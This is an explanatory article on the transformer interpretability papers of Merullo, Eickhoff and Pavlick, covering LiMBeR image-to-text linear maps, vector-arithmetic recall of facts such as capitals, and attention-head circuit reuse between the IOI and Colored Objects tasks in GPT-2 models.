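# The work of Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on transformer mechanisms

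## The four papers and the parts of a transformer they study

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick are computer scientists who wrote four papers together between 2022 and 2024 on how transformer language models represent information and move it around. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that it multiplies its inputs by, until the predictions are good. Because no one writes the steps of the computation by hand, researchers who want to know them have to work them out afterwards. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to turning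 a compiled program back into readable source code. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick take much of their vocabulary from that paper, which came from the AI company Anthropic.

### The authors

Merullo is the first author of all four papers, which he wrote as a doctoral student at Brown University, with Pavlick and Eickhoff as his advisers. Eickhoff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the supervision as running from 2020 to 2025 and gives the dissertation's title as "Simple Mechanisms Underlying Complex Behaviors in Transformer Language Models", which is also a fair description of the papers' subject. Merullo then became a research scientist at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he has continued to work on related subjects. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), for example, studies how a model's weights hold memorized text.

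Pavlick runs a lab at Brown University that studies how people and machines understand language. The university's *Ellie Pavlick* page lists her as an associate professor of computer science and linguistics, and as director of a National Science Foundation institute on AI assistants. She is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *AI human understanding and values* (2025).

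Eickhoff taught at Brown from 2018 to 2022 and then moved to the University of Tübingen in Germany, where he directs an institute for medical informatics. The first paper lists his affiliation as Brown, and the other three list it as Tübingen. Most of his own research is on other subjects. On his laboratory's page, *Carsten Eickhoff*, he describes it as computational methods for better medical care, and his article for the research blog Machine Learning for Science is about health advice from chatbots. He was, however, the senior author of a further paper with Merullo and Catherine Chen, which applies causal interventions to the neural networks inside search engines. His published views on language models' mechanisms appear in the joint papers, whose claims belong to all the co-authors. Louis Castricato, also at Brown, co-wrote the first paper but not the other three.

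### Four questions and a shared thesis

The first paper, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), tests whether a single linear map, meaning one matrix multiplication, can carry an image from a vision model into a language model trained only on text, without changing either model. This bears on a dispute over whether a model that learns only from text can form concepts that reflect the physical world.

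Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) next studied factual recall, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They examined whether a model completing "the capital of Poland is" can get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" simply by adding a vector, as in word2vec, an older method that represents each word by one fixed list of numbers.

Later that year, the same three authors studied attention heads, the units that copy information between positions in a text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether a model uses the same heads for tasks that look unrelated. The last paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), studies the signals that pass between heads in different layers. It examines what form those signals take and whether they can explain why a model's recall of a list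 item depends on the item's position in the list.

The vector-arithmetic paper appeared at NAACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference, according to the ACL Anthology's page *Jack Merullo*. The circuit paper appeared at ICLR and *Talking Heads* at NeurIPS, both machine-learning conferences, in the same year, according to ML Anthology's page *Merullo, Jack*.

The thesis that connects the papers is clearest in the one on circuits. A circuit is the set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour. By 2023 researchers had traced several in detail, each for a single narrow task. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that, in the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task in its own way, and "having a circuit for every task would leave us no better off" than having the whole model. They hope that researchers can instead explain a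 model's behaviour with "a relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks". In the vector-arithmetic paper, they raise a weaker version of this idea, that behaviours which look complicated might rest on a sequence of simple operations.

The image paper fits this thesis only loosely, because it studies what two separate models have in common and doesn't examine the computation inside either. Like the later work, it uses the simplest tool that could do the job. If one matrix is enough to translate between two models, any structure they share must have been there before anyone connected them.

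Pavlick brought the later work together in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models* (Pavlick, 2024), a talk she gave in November 2024 at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. She presents two "proofs of concept". The first is that models represent relations abstractly. She contrasts two ways a model might name Warsaw as the capital of Poland. It could rely on associations, with "Poland", "capital" and "of" each making "Warsaw" more likely, or it could infer a function from an example, f(France) = Paris, and apply that function to Poland. The second is that models have modular building blocks that they reuse in different tasks. She credits Merullo and Eickhoff for both, and Qinan Yu for work on the first. In her closing slides, she warns that "Methods are new and primitive. We cannot take results for granted", and that the field has no good measure of its own success.

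### One sentence through a transformer

Pavlick uses the sentence "Cats like to drink ___" to show what each part of a transformer does.

The model first looks up a vector for each token. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this is a list of 768 numbers, to which the model adds a second vector for the token's place in the text. Each of the four positions now has a running vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small, and every layer changes them in only one way, by adding something:

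new vector = old vector + the layer's output

The running vector at a position is the **residual stream**. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and whatever one layer adds stays there for all later ones unless some layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can separate its terms and study what each component contributed to the final vector.

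A component can write along only a few directions in the 768-dimensional stream, and a later component can read along the same ones. These directions span a subspace, and using different subspaces lets many messages share one vector. Dimensions are still scarce. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

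Two kinds of component add to the vectors. **Attention heads** are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The prediction for the blank comes from the vector at the last position, which started out as "drink". To predict "milk" and not "beer", the model needs that vector to include the information that the sentence is about cats. A head can read this information from the position of "Cats" and add it to the vector at "drink". GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each layer. Researchers refer to them by layer and number, counting from zero, so "9.9" means layer 9, head 9.

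A head's work splits into two independent decisions, each with its own matrix. The **QK matrix** (for "query" and "key") decides where the head looks. It takes the vector at the current position and the vector at each position up to that point, and gives every pair a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The **OV matrix** ("output" and "value") decides what the head copies from the places it looks at. If *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j* and *a*ⱼ the weight on that position, the head adds

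*a*₁·OV·*x*₁ + *a*₂·OV·*x*₂ + … 

to the current position. Suppose that a head at "drink" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Cats", 0.2 on "drink" itself and 0.05 on each of the other two words. Its output is then mostly whatever the OV matrix extracts from the vector at "Cats". A different OV matrix with the same weights would copy something else from the same place. In GPT-2 Small both matrices measure 768 by 768, but each is the product of two thin matrices with an inner size of 64, so a head can read from and write to at most 64 dimensions of the stream. *Talking Heads* depends on this fact, since its authors search for signals that occupy far fewer dimensions still.

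By the middle layers, the vector at "Cats" may hold much besides the word itself. Pavlick compares the positions to registers, the small storage slots in a computer's processor, because heads read from them and write to them, and they can in principle contain anything. This is one reason why we cannot determine what a head copies just by looking at which words it attends to.

The other component in each layer is the **feed-forward network** (FFN), which some papers call an MLP. It takes the vector at a single position, transforms it without looking at any other position, and adds the result to the stream. In Pavlick's example, the vector at the last position now holds information from both "cats" and "drink", and the FFN adds "milk" and "meow", words that appear nowhere in the sentence. On her account, FFNs bring in what the model learned in training, while heads move around what the text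 already contains. This is a working picture and partly a hypothesis, which the vector-arithmetic paper tests. FFNs had also been studied less than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analysed, and say they had made much less progress in understanding them.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output matrix. This gives one score, or **logit**, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (Transformers also rescale the vectors at several points, a step that this description leaves out, as Elhage and colleagues mostly do.)

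### Early decoding and activation patching

Every vector in the residual stream has the same size as the final one, so a researcher can apply the output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. This method is called **early decoding**, and an anonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 as the "logit lens". If *x* is the vector after some middle layer and *E* is the output matrix, softmax(*Ex*) shows which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Merullo and colleagues liken the method to the "print statements" that programmers add to code to watch a value change.

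Pavlick illustrates it with lists of the top candidates for the next word after "Cats like to drink". In layers near the bottom, the top candidates are "the", "a" and "of". In higher layers they are drinks, led first by "water" and "beer", then by "water" and "juice", and finally by "milk". The lists are a teaching example, but researchers can get real lists of this kind for any sentence.

Early decoding can miss information in a middle layer, because the output matrix was trained to decode vectors from the last layer and may not translate the middle layer's vectors into any sensible word. Merullo and colleagues treat the top word at a layer as what the stream "represents" there. That is reasonable shorthand, though a vector with room for many messages surely represents more than one word. The method also only observes the model, so if "milk" becomes the top word after layer 8, this does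 not prove that any particular head or FFN put it there, or that the model would fail without that component.

Researchers intervene on the model to get a causal answer. **Activation patching** replaces one component's output with the output the same component produces on another input. Suppose the two inputs are "Cats like to drink" and "Bees like to drink", the second of which the model should complete with "nectar". Suppose also that both have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. The researcher runs the model on the bee sentence and saves the output of every head. She then runs it on the cat sentence, but replaces one head's output with the one saved from the bee sentence. All later layers compute as usual from the altered vector.

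The usual measure of the effect is the **logit difference**, here the score of "milk" minus the score of "nectar". If it is 3 in the normal run and falls to 0.5 with the patch, the head carried much of the information about which animal the sentence concerns. If it stays at 3, the head did not matter for this choice, though it may matter elsewhere. The choice of the second input is important because patching can detect only differences between the two inputs. For example, comparing cats with bees will not reveal the heads that recognise that the sentence is about drinking, since both sentences are.

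Patching a head also changes the input of every head in later layers, so the plain method mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with its indirect effects. The circuit paper therefore uses a refinement, path patching, which follows chosen routes through the model. Merullo and colleagues first look for the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then for the heads that most influence those, and work backwards until they have accounted for the behaviour. They trace only routes between attention heads and let the FFNs recompute their outputs from whatever reaches them, so their circuits consist of heads and do not include FFNs as separate parts.

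Researchers can use this procedure to test the worry that every task has its own circuit. They can trace the circuit for a well-studied task, such as working out who receives the gift in a sentence about two people, then trace another for a task with different words and grammar, and count the heads that appear in both. But a head might do unrelated jobs in the two tasks, so to make a convincing case for reuse, they also have to show that the shared heads play the same roles and affect one another in the same way.

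## Linear maps from images to text, and vector addition in recall

Before turning to circuits, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tried in each of their first two papers to explain something complicated with a single linear operation.

### One matrix between two frozen models

Merullo and colleagues call their image method LiMBeR, for "Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces". It connects an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. Both stay frozen, meaning that training doesn't change their weights. The encoder BEIT, for example, produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers for each picture, one vector per patch. A matrix *P* converts each patch vector *v* into a vector *Pv* of 4,096 numbers, the size of GPT-J's token vectors. GPT-J receives the converted vectors as if they were the first tokens of a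 text, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption. Researchers call such vectors soft prompts because they take the place of words in the input but match no word in the vocabulary.

Merullo and colleagues trained only *P*. They adjusted it over 15,000 steps, using three million captioned images, to make GPT-J more likely to produce the right captions.

They compared image encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP learned to match pictures with full captions. NFRN50 learned to sort pictures into labelled classes, so it saw no sentences but picked up distinctions expressed by English nouns. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, without labels. Encoders with random weights served as a control. They also trained their own copy of MAGMA, an earlier design that uses CLIP and GPT-J but tunes both models along with the connection between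 them.

| Encoder | Captions (NoCaps, CIDEr-D) | Names the right animal | Questions about images, 4 examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NFRN50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50, random weights | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |
| MAGMA, tuned jointly | 38.7 | – | 41.5% |

The CIDEr-D score rewards accurate, informative words in a caption. With CLIP, the single matrix beat MAGMA at captioning and came close to it at answering questions, so tuning the two big models had helped very little.

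BEIT is the more interesting case because it was trained without text, and GPT-J was trained without images. BEIT's captions scored about four times as high as those from random encoders, and when they named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one. On average, the wrong animal named most often shared 62% of the true animal's listed properties, such as stripes or claws, compared with 68% for NFRN50 and 59% for CLIP. However, GPT-J answered questions better with no image than with BEIT's soft prompts.

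Merullo and colleagues suspected that BEIT doesn't separate things that look alike but have different names. They tested this with a version of BEIT further trained on image classification, which scored 45.3 on captioning, higher than CLIP. This is the paper's best evidence that labels matter, because the architecture and the number of soft prompts stay the same. The gap between CLIP and NFRN50 is harder to interpret because CLIP supplies 144 soft prompts per picture and NFRN50 only two, a difference Merullo and colleagues did not control for. GPT-J can also add likely guesses to a caption, such as a sandcastle once it has mentioned a beach.

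### Where the translation happens

The authors take LiMBeR's success as a sign that vision models and language models organise concepts in similar ways. Another possible explanation is that the soft prompts mean nothing as language and GPT-J's 28 layers do the translating, since training favours any *P* that leads GPT-J to the right caption.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the BEIT version of LiMBeR. The researchers replaced each soft prompt with the five nearest tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary and measured how well those tokens described the picture. The soft prompts scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, while GPT-J's finished captions scored 23.62. The researchers then looked for individual units in GPT-J's FFNs that respond to something in a picture and promote a related word. One unit in layer 14 responds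 to horses and promotes words such as "horses" and "racing". Switching off the 6,400 units that contributed most to a caption's first noun, about 1.4% of all FFN units, cut the probability of that noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside the language model.

The ablation result is solid, but later work casts doubt on the comparison with vocabulary tokens. A token's entry in the vocabulary is its vector before the model has processed any context. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared image vectors with the vectors that a language model computes for words in real sentences. Across 15 vision-language models, this method gave a sensible description for 68% of the image vectors, compared with 32% and 24% for two methods that rely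 on the vocabulary. Image vectors at the input most resembled word vectors from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16, as if they had already passed through the early layers. Most of these models connected images to text with a small nonlinear network, though linear maps also gave interpretable vectors. GPT-J was not among the models tested, so nobody has shown that the 2023 comparison would give a different result on LiMBeR itself.

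Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, found the same on a much larger scale. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion parameters, through a nonlinear adapter with 50 million parameters. Under early decoding, patches that show a dog begin to read as "dog" only in the middle layers. With a method that accounts for how the remaining layers will change a vector, they read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A linear classifier could already tell object from background in the adapter's output, with a score of 0.96 where 1 is perfect, and GLM's layers together added at most 0.03. So the concepts seem to come from the vision side and the language model seems to put them into words. But the encoder came from Kimi K2.6, which already handled both images and text, so this setup is closer to LiMBeR with CLIP than with BEIT.

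Researchers now debate more widely whether models trained separately come to share a representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one representation of the world as they grow, whatever data they learn from. Their main evidence was that a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model overlap with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test on larger collections. The ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 13.5% among 1,024 pairs and by 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, two models can share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, which is very close to what LiMBeR showed for BEIT.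 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute part of the disagreement to the measures, since overlapping neighbours are much weaker evidence than a shared overall geometry.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) report a closer match in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They compared the directions that push each model towards naming a given thing, and looked for a rotation that carries one model's directions onto another's. This is a stricter test than LiMBeR's, because a rotation cannot stretch or skew the space. They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others. A direction from a language model, once rotated, raised the right object's score in an image classifier above almost all other classes. The classifiers had never seen text, but like NFRN50 they had learned from pictures sorted into 1,000 labelled classes, which is indirect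 help from language by LiMBeR's definition. The result therefore does not show how finely a model like BEIT would match.

### Adding a vector to get from Poland to Warsaw

In word2vec, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "Poland" from "Warsaw", so adding that difference to any country's vector gives roughly the vector for its capital. In their second paper, Merullo and colleagues looked for this kind of vector addition inside transformers, mostly in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium.

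Merullo and colleagues use a prompt that gives one country and its capital as an example, then asks for the capital of Poland. With early decoding, they read off the model's top next word at the last position after each layer. The first layers yield nonsense. The top word is "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The task can be seen as computing the function capital(Poland) = Warsaw, where the model first produces the argument and then replaces it with the value. They saw the same switch at similar relative depths in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

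In the Poland example, the switch happens when the layer-19 FFN adds its output, *o*, to the residual stream:

vector that decodes as "Poland" + *o* = vector that decodes as "Warsaw"

This alone proves little, because some vector always connects any two points. The FFN might have retrieved Warsaw specifically, in which case *o* would not work for any other country. If *o* represents the relation itself, adding it should also turn "China" into "Beijing".

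To find out, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick saved *o* from a single run and moved it into prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". They replaced the FFN outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, and did the same with vectors for uppercasing a word and for putting a verb into the past tense. The target word ("Beijing" in this example) became the model's top prediction in 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for uppercasing and 7.8% for past tense.

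These rates are modest, though the target usually moved up even when it did not reach first place. The right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of the capital cases, and sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The uppercasing targets started higher, at about 5th place.

Changing a single layer was not enough to make the target the top prediction, so the intervention covers six FFNs and also removes whatever they would normally have added. A further experiment on uppercasing helps to rule out this removal as the explanation. The model had to name an object's colour with a capital letter. The intact model got 41% right, and 4.5% with the FFNs in the top third of its layers removed. Adding the uppercasing vector in their place raised this to 29.5%, while subtracting the same vector lowered it to zero, so much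 of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

### What happens without the FFNs

If late FFNs supply information that the prompt lacks, removing them should hurt performance only when the answer is not already in the prompt. The colour task can test this with two prompts that differ by one character. Each prompt gives one worked example, then describes an object, such as a brown sheet of paper, and asks for its colour. If the answer in the example is "Silver", the model should reply with the capitalised "Brown", which appears nowhere in the prompt. If it is "silver", the model can copy "brown" from the prompt.

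Merullo and colleagues removed FFNs from each model, starting at the top. From BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, they removed 24 FFNs containing 39 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to produce the capitalised word, and by 17 points when it could copy the word. The FFNs supply a capital letter in this task rather than a fact about the world, but the same pattern appeared with capital cities, and in all six models tested. The two versions of the capital-cities task are less closely matched, because the version that allows copying states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. In that version "Warsaw" appears early, without "Poland" appearing first.

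The authors report several limits to the mechanism. It appears only for one-to-one relations, and not reliably for all of those, since plural nouns mostly did not show it. In many-to-one relations, such as countries to languages or people to nationalities, the argument never rises to the top. Yet GPT-2 Medium gives the right language 71% of the time and the right nationality 73%, so it must have some other way to recall them. In GPT-J, the transplanted vector worked well for uppercasing but only weakly for capitals and past tense. The authors suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they did not find the right layers to change.

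### A second route to the same capital

GPT-2 Medium doesn't always use this mechanism, even for capitals. In an appendix to the circuit paper, Merullo and colleagues traced how the model completes prompts like "The capital of France is" for 47 countries whose names and capitals are single tokens. The FFNs in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 build up the vector at the position of "France". Attention heads in later layers then attend from "is" to "France" and promote "Paris". Most of these are mover heads, which usually promote whatever token they attend to, but here they extract an attribute of the token. Geva and colleagues had described factual recall in similar terms in 2023.

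The two accounts involve much the same steps in a different order. In the vector-addition account, the country's name reaches the last position first, and an FFN there converts it into the capital. In the circuit account, FFNs first add information at the country's position, and heads then move the capital to the last position. FFNs do much of the recall and heads move information in both accounts, but a researcher who looked only at the last position would miss where recall happens in the circuit account.

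The authors guess that the model falls back on vector addition when it has failed to enrich the subject early on. The heads would then copy only the subject's name, and the late FFNs would have to complete the recall. The authors did not test this, and because the two studies used different prompts, we cannot tell what determines which route the model uses.

### When relations are linear

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suggest one reason why the arithmetic can look so imprecise. A word's vector holds its spelling and grammar as well as its meaning, and these can get in the way. In Llama-2-7b they picked out 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words, and added up the heads' OV matrices to get one matrix *L*, which keeps what those heads read. Then they tested whether

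*L*·Athens − *L*·Greece + *L*·China

lies closest to *L*·Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, against 47% with the raw vectors. For changes of word form, such as "code" to "coding", heads that copy exact tokens gave a better matrix. Keeping only the 256 strongest of *L*'s 4,096 directions did no damage. This is evidence about how the model arranges words, and it does not show that Llama adds such a vector when it answers a question.

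Addition is also only the simplest kind of linear relation. A more general form is

answer ≈ *W*·*s* + *b*

where *s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer, *W* a matrix and *b* a fixed vector. If *W* leaves *s* unchanged, what remains is plain vector addition. Researchers estimate *W* from the model's derivatives, which measure how the final vector responds to small changes in *s*, averaged over a few examples.

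Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the effect of *W* with and without *b* in GPT-J. For 14 relations between word forms, *W* alone reproduced the model's answer 90% of the time, and *W* with *b* 95%. Addition alone failed on these relations, including in a version they modelled on the vector-arithmetic paper. For facts and word meanings, *W* alone reproduced only 40% of answers and the full form 61%, so the added vector matters more there. This may help to explain why the past-tense vector worked so poorly in GPT-J. However, the two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because Xia and Kalita approximate the whole path from subject to answer, while the transplants affect only its last stage.

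Merullo returned to the subject with Smith and other colleagues, but without Eickhoff or Pavlick, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They examined why some factual relations take this linear form and others do not. They fitted a *W* and *b* for each relation and measured how often an edit based on them could change the model's answer to a chosen one, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text. The two measures correlated strongly, at *r* = 0.82 in the OLMo models. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held even early in training, if the pairs had already appeared often enough.

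The finding agrees with the guess in the 2023 paper that the capital vector fails for countries that rarely appear in the model's training data. It is still a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not train a model on altered data to see whether the linear form would change too. Recall also does not depend on the linear form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star in 84% of cases, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does this.

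## Attention heads shared between tasks

Some of the mover heads that retrieve "Paris" in a sentence about France also work in tasks that need no knowledge of the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied this kind of overlap in their paper on circuits. They started from the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and looked for its parts in a task with different words and grammar.

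### The IOI circuit

After "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", the next word should be "Matthew". The circuit predicts this by ruling out the name that occurs twice.

This begins at the second "Robert", where **duplicate token heads** attend to the first "Robert" and add a signal that the name is a repeat. **Induction heads** also detect the repeat, but they attend to the word that followed the first "Robert", here "had".

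At the last word, "to", **inhibition heads** attend to the second "Robert", pick up the repeat signal and write their own signal into the residual stream at "to". In this task, the **mover heads** in later layers attend to names. The inhibition heads' signal steers them away from "Robert", so they attend mostly to "Matthew" and raise its score.

GPT-2 Small did too poorly on the second task to be useful, so Merullo and colleagues switched to GPT-2 Medium and first had to find the IOI circuit again. They found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 test sentences.

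**Negative mover heads**, which lower the score of whatever token they attend to, work better in the larger model, GPT-2 Medium, than in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small they lower the score of the right name, which Wang and colleagues took to be a hedge against confident mistakes. In GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the score of "Robert", the wrong answer. It has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head.

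### Path patching

Path patching isolates a head's direct effect by holding the other heads still.

It needs a second sentence with a different answer, such as one in which Matthew gives the ring. To measure how one head (the sender) affects a later one (the receiver), the researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the first sentence and save every component's output.
2. Do the same for the second sentence.
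3. Run the second sentence again, but with the sender's output from the first. Keep all other later heads at their saved outputs and let only the receiver compute a new one.
4. Run the second sentence once more with the receiver's new output in place, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

The feed-forward networks recompute their outputs throughout. The receiver can also be the final logits, or just one part of a head, such as its query (where it attends) or its values (what it copies).

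Merullo and colleagues worked backwards through the IOI circuit from the logits. The mover heads had the largest effect on the logits, and the inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) had the largest effect on the mover heads' queries. The researchers then found the duplicate token and induction heads by patching into the inhibition heads' values.

### The Colored Objects circuit

In the Colored Objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three new objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

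Suppose the question is about the pencil. Duplicate token and induction heads connect "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the list. **Content gatherer heads**, mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, attend from the last position to "pencil" and "color" in the question and copy information from those words to the last position. The mover heads then attend to the three colours and promote the one they attend to most. Of these, heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute most, and both are also mover heads in IOI.

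The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects both detect a repeated word and use the repetition to steer the mover heads. In IOI, the repeated word is the one to avoid, while in Colored Objects the repetition helps to find the word to choose.

Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherer heads by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9% on average.

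The inhibition heads are also active in this task, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle.

### How much the circuits overlap

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects together contain 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. Only IOI uses the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only Colored Objects uses the three content gatherer heads. They chose 2% as the smallest cut-off that included the important heads for both tasks, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

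For comparison, they traced circuits for two more tasks. In Greater Than, the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to "17" with a plausible pair of digits. World Capitals is the capital-city task described earlier. The published overlaps are much lower, but they aren't directly comparable with the 78%. FFNs contribute heavily to both of these tasks and are included in their circuits, while the IOI and Colored Objects circuits leave FFNs out by design. The last column of the table counts only attention heads.

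| Circuit | Compared with | Published overlap | Share of the circuit's heads found in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | IOI | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Greater Than | Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Greater Than | IOI | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| World Capitals | Both | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Colored Objects still stands out, but less sharply. More than half of the heads in the World Capitals circuit also work in the other two tasks, and all of these shared heads are mover heads.

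Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because it seemed to require a strategy like the one used in IOI. The 78% overlap is therefore an estimate of how much two similar procedures share, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from two tasks picked at random.

### The repair experiment

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the shared heads also affect one another in the same way in both tasks by switching on the part of the IOI circuit that the model does not use for Colored Objects. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention from the last position equally between the two wrong colours.

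Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The experimenter has to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones, so the intervention is not a usable fix. The rise in accuracy is also not very informative on its own, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and aiming it at wrong answers is bound to help. Inhibition head 12.3 has a weaker effect of the same kind.

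The better evidence comes from the mover heads, which the intervention did not directly change. If the connections between heads in IOI also work here, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues measured this on the 496 examples that the model had already got right, so the change isn't a by-product of wrong answers becoming right ones. The negative mover head can't have caused the shift in attention either, because it is in layer 19, the main mover heads are in layers 15 to 19, and a head affects only later layers.

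The link from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore seems to work outside the task in which researchers found it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick suspect that timing keeps the model from using it unaided. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late. They did not test this explanation. Some errors have a simpler cause. For example, mover head 19.15 attends too strongly to the word "brown".

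### The same head or the same function

Merullo and colleagues also looked at two bigger models, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of these heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL.

The cut-off is stricter in the bigger models, since ten heads are 2.6% of those in GPT-2 Medium but only 0.8% of the 1,200 in GPT2-XL. Even so, the trend is evidence against the idea that a model has one fixed set of heads for copying. The authors point out that a larger model has more routes from input to output, and so less need to reuse the same one.

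The heads' functions carried over between tasks better than their importance did. Of the ten most important IOI heads in GPT2-XL, four act as mover heads in both tasks and one as a negative mover head, although none of them ranks in the top ten for Colored Objects. We therefore need to separate two claims. The stronger claim is that a model uses the same head in different tasks, in which case a researcher who has identified it once can look for it again. The weaker claim is that a model uses the same kind of operation, possibly in different heads. Researchers would then know which roles to look for, but would have to find the heads afresh for each task.

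### Changing the prompt but not the task

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small still works when the prompt changes. They added a remark that Mary was happy after the part where John and Mary go to the store and before the part where John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so ruling out the repeated name should no longer work. The model still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

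When Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit for these prompts, they found all 26 of the original heads and no new ones. Besides the original 110 connections, the circuit needed 10 from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats. With a third "Mary", it needed 20 extra connections. This is very strong reuse, though only within one task.

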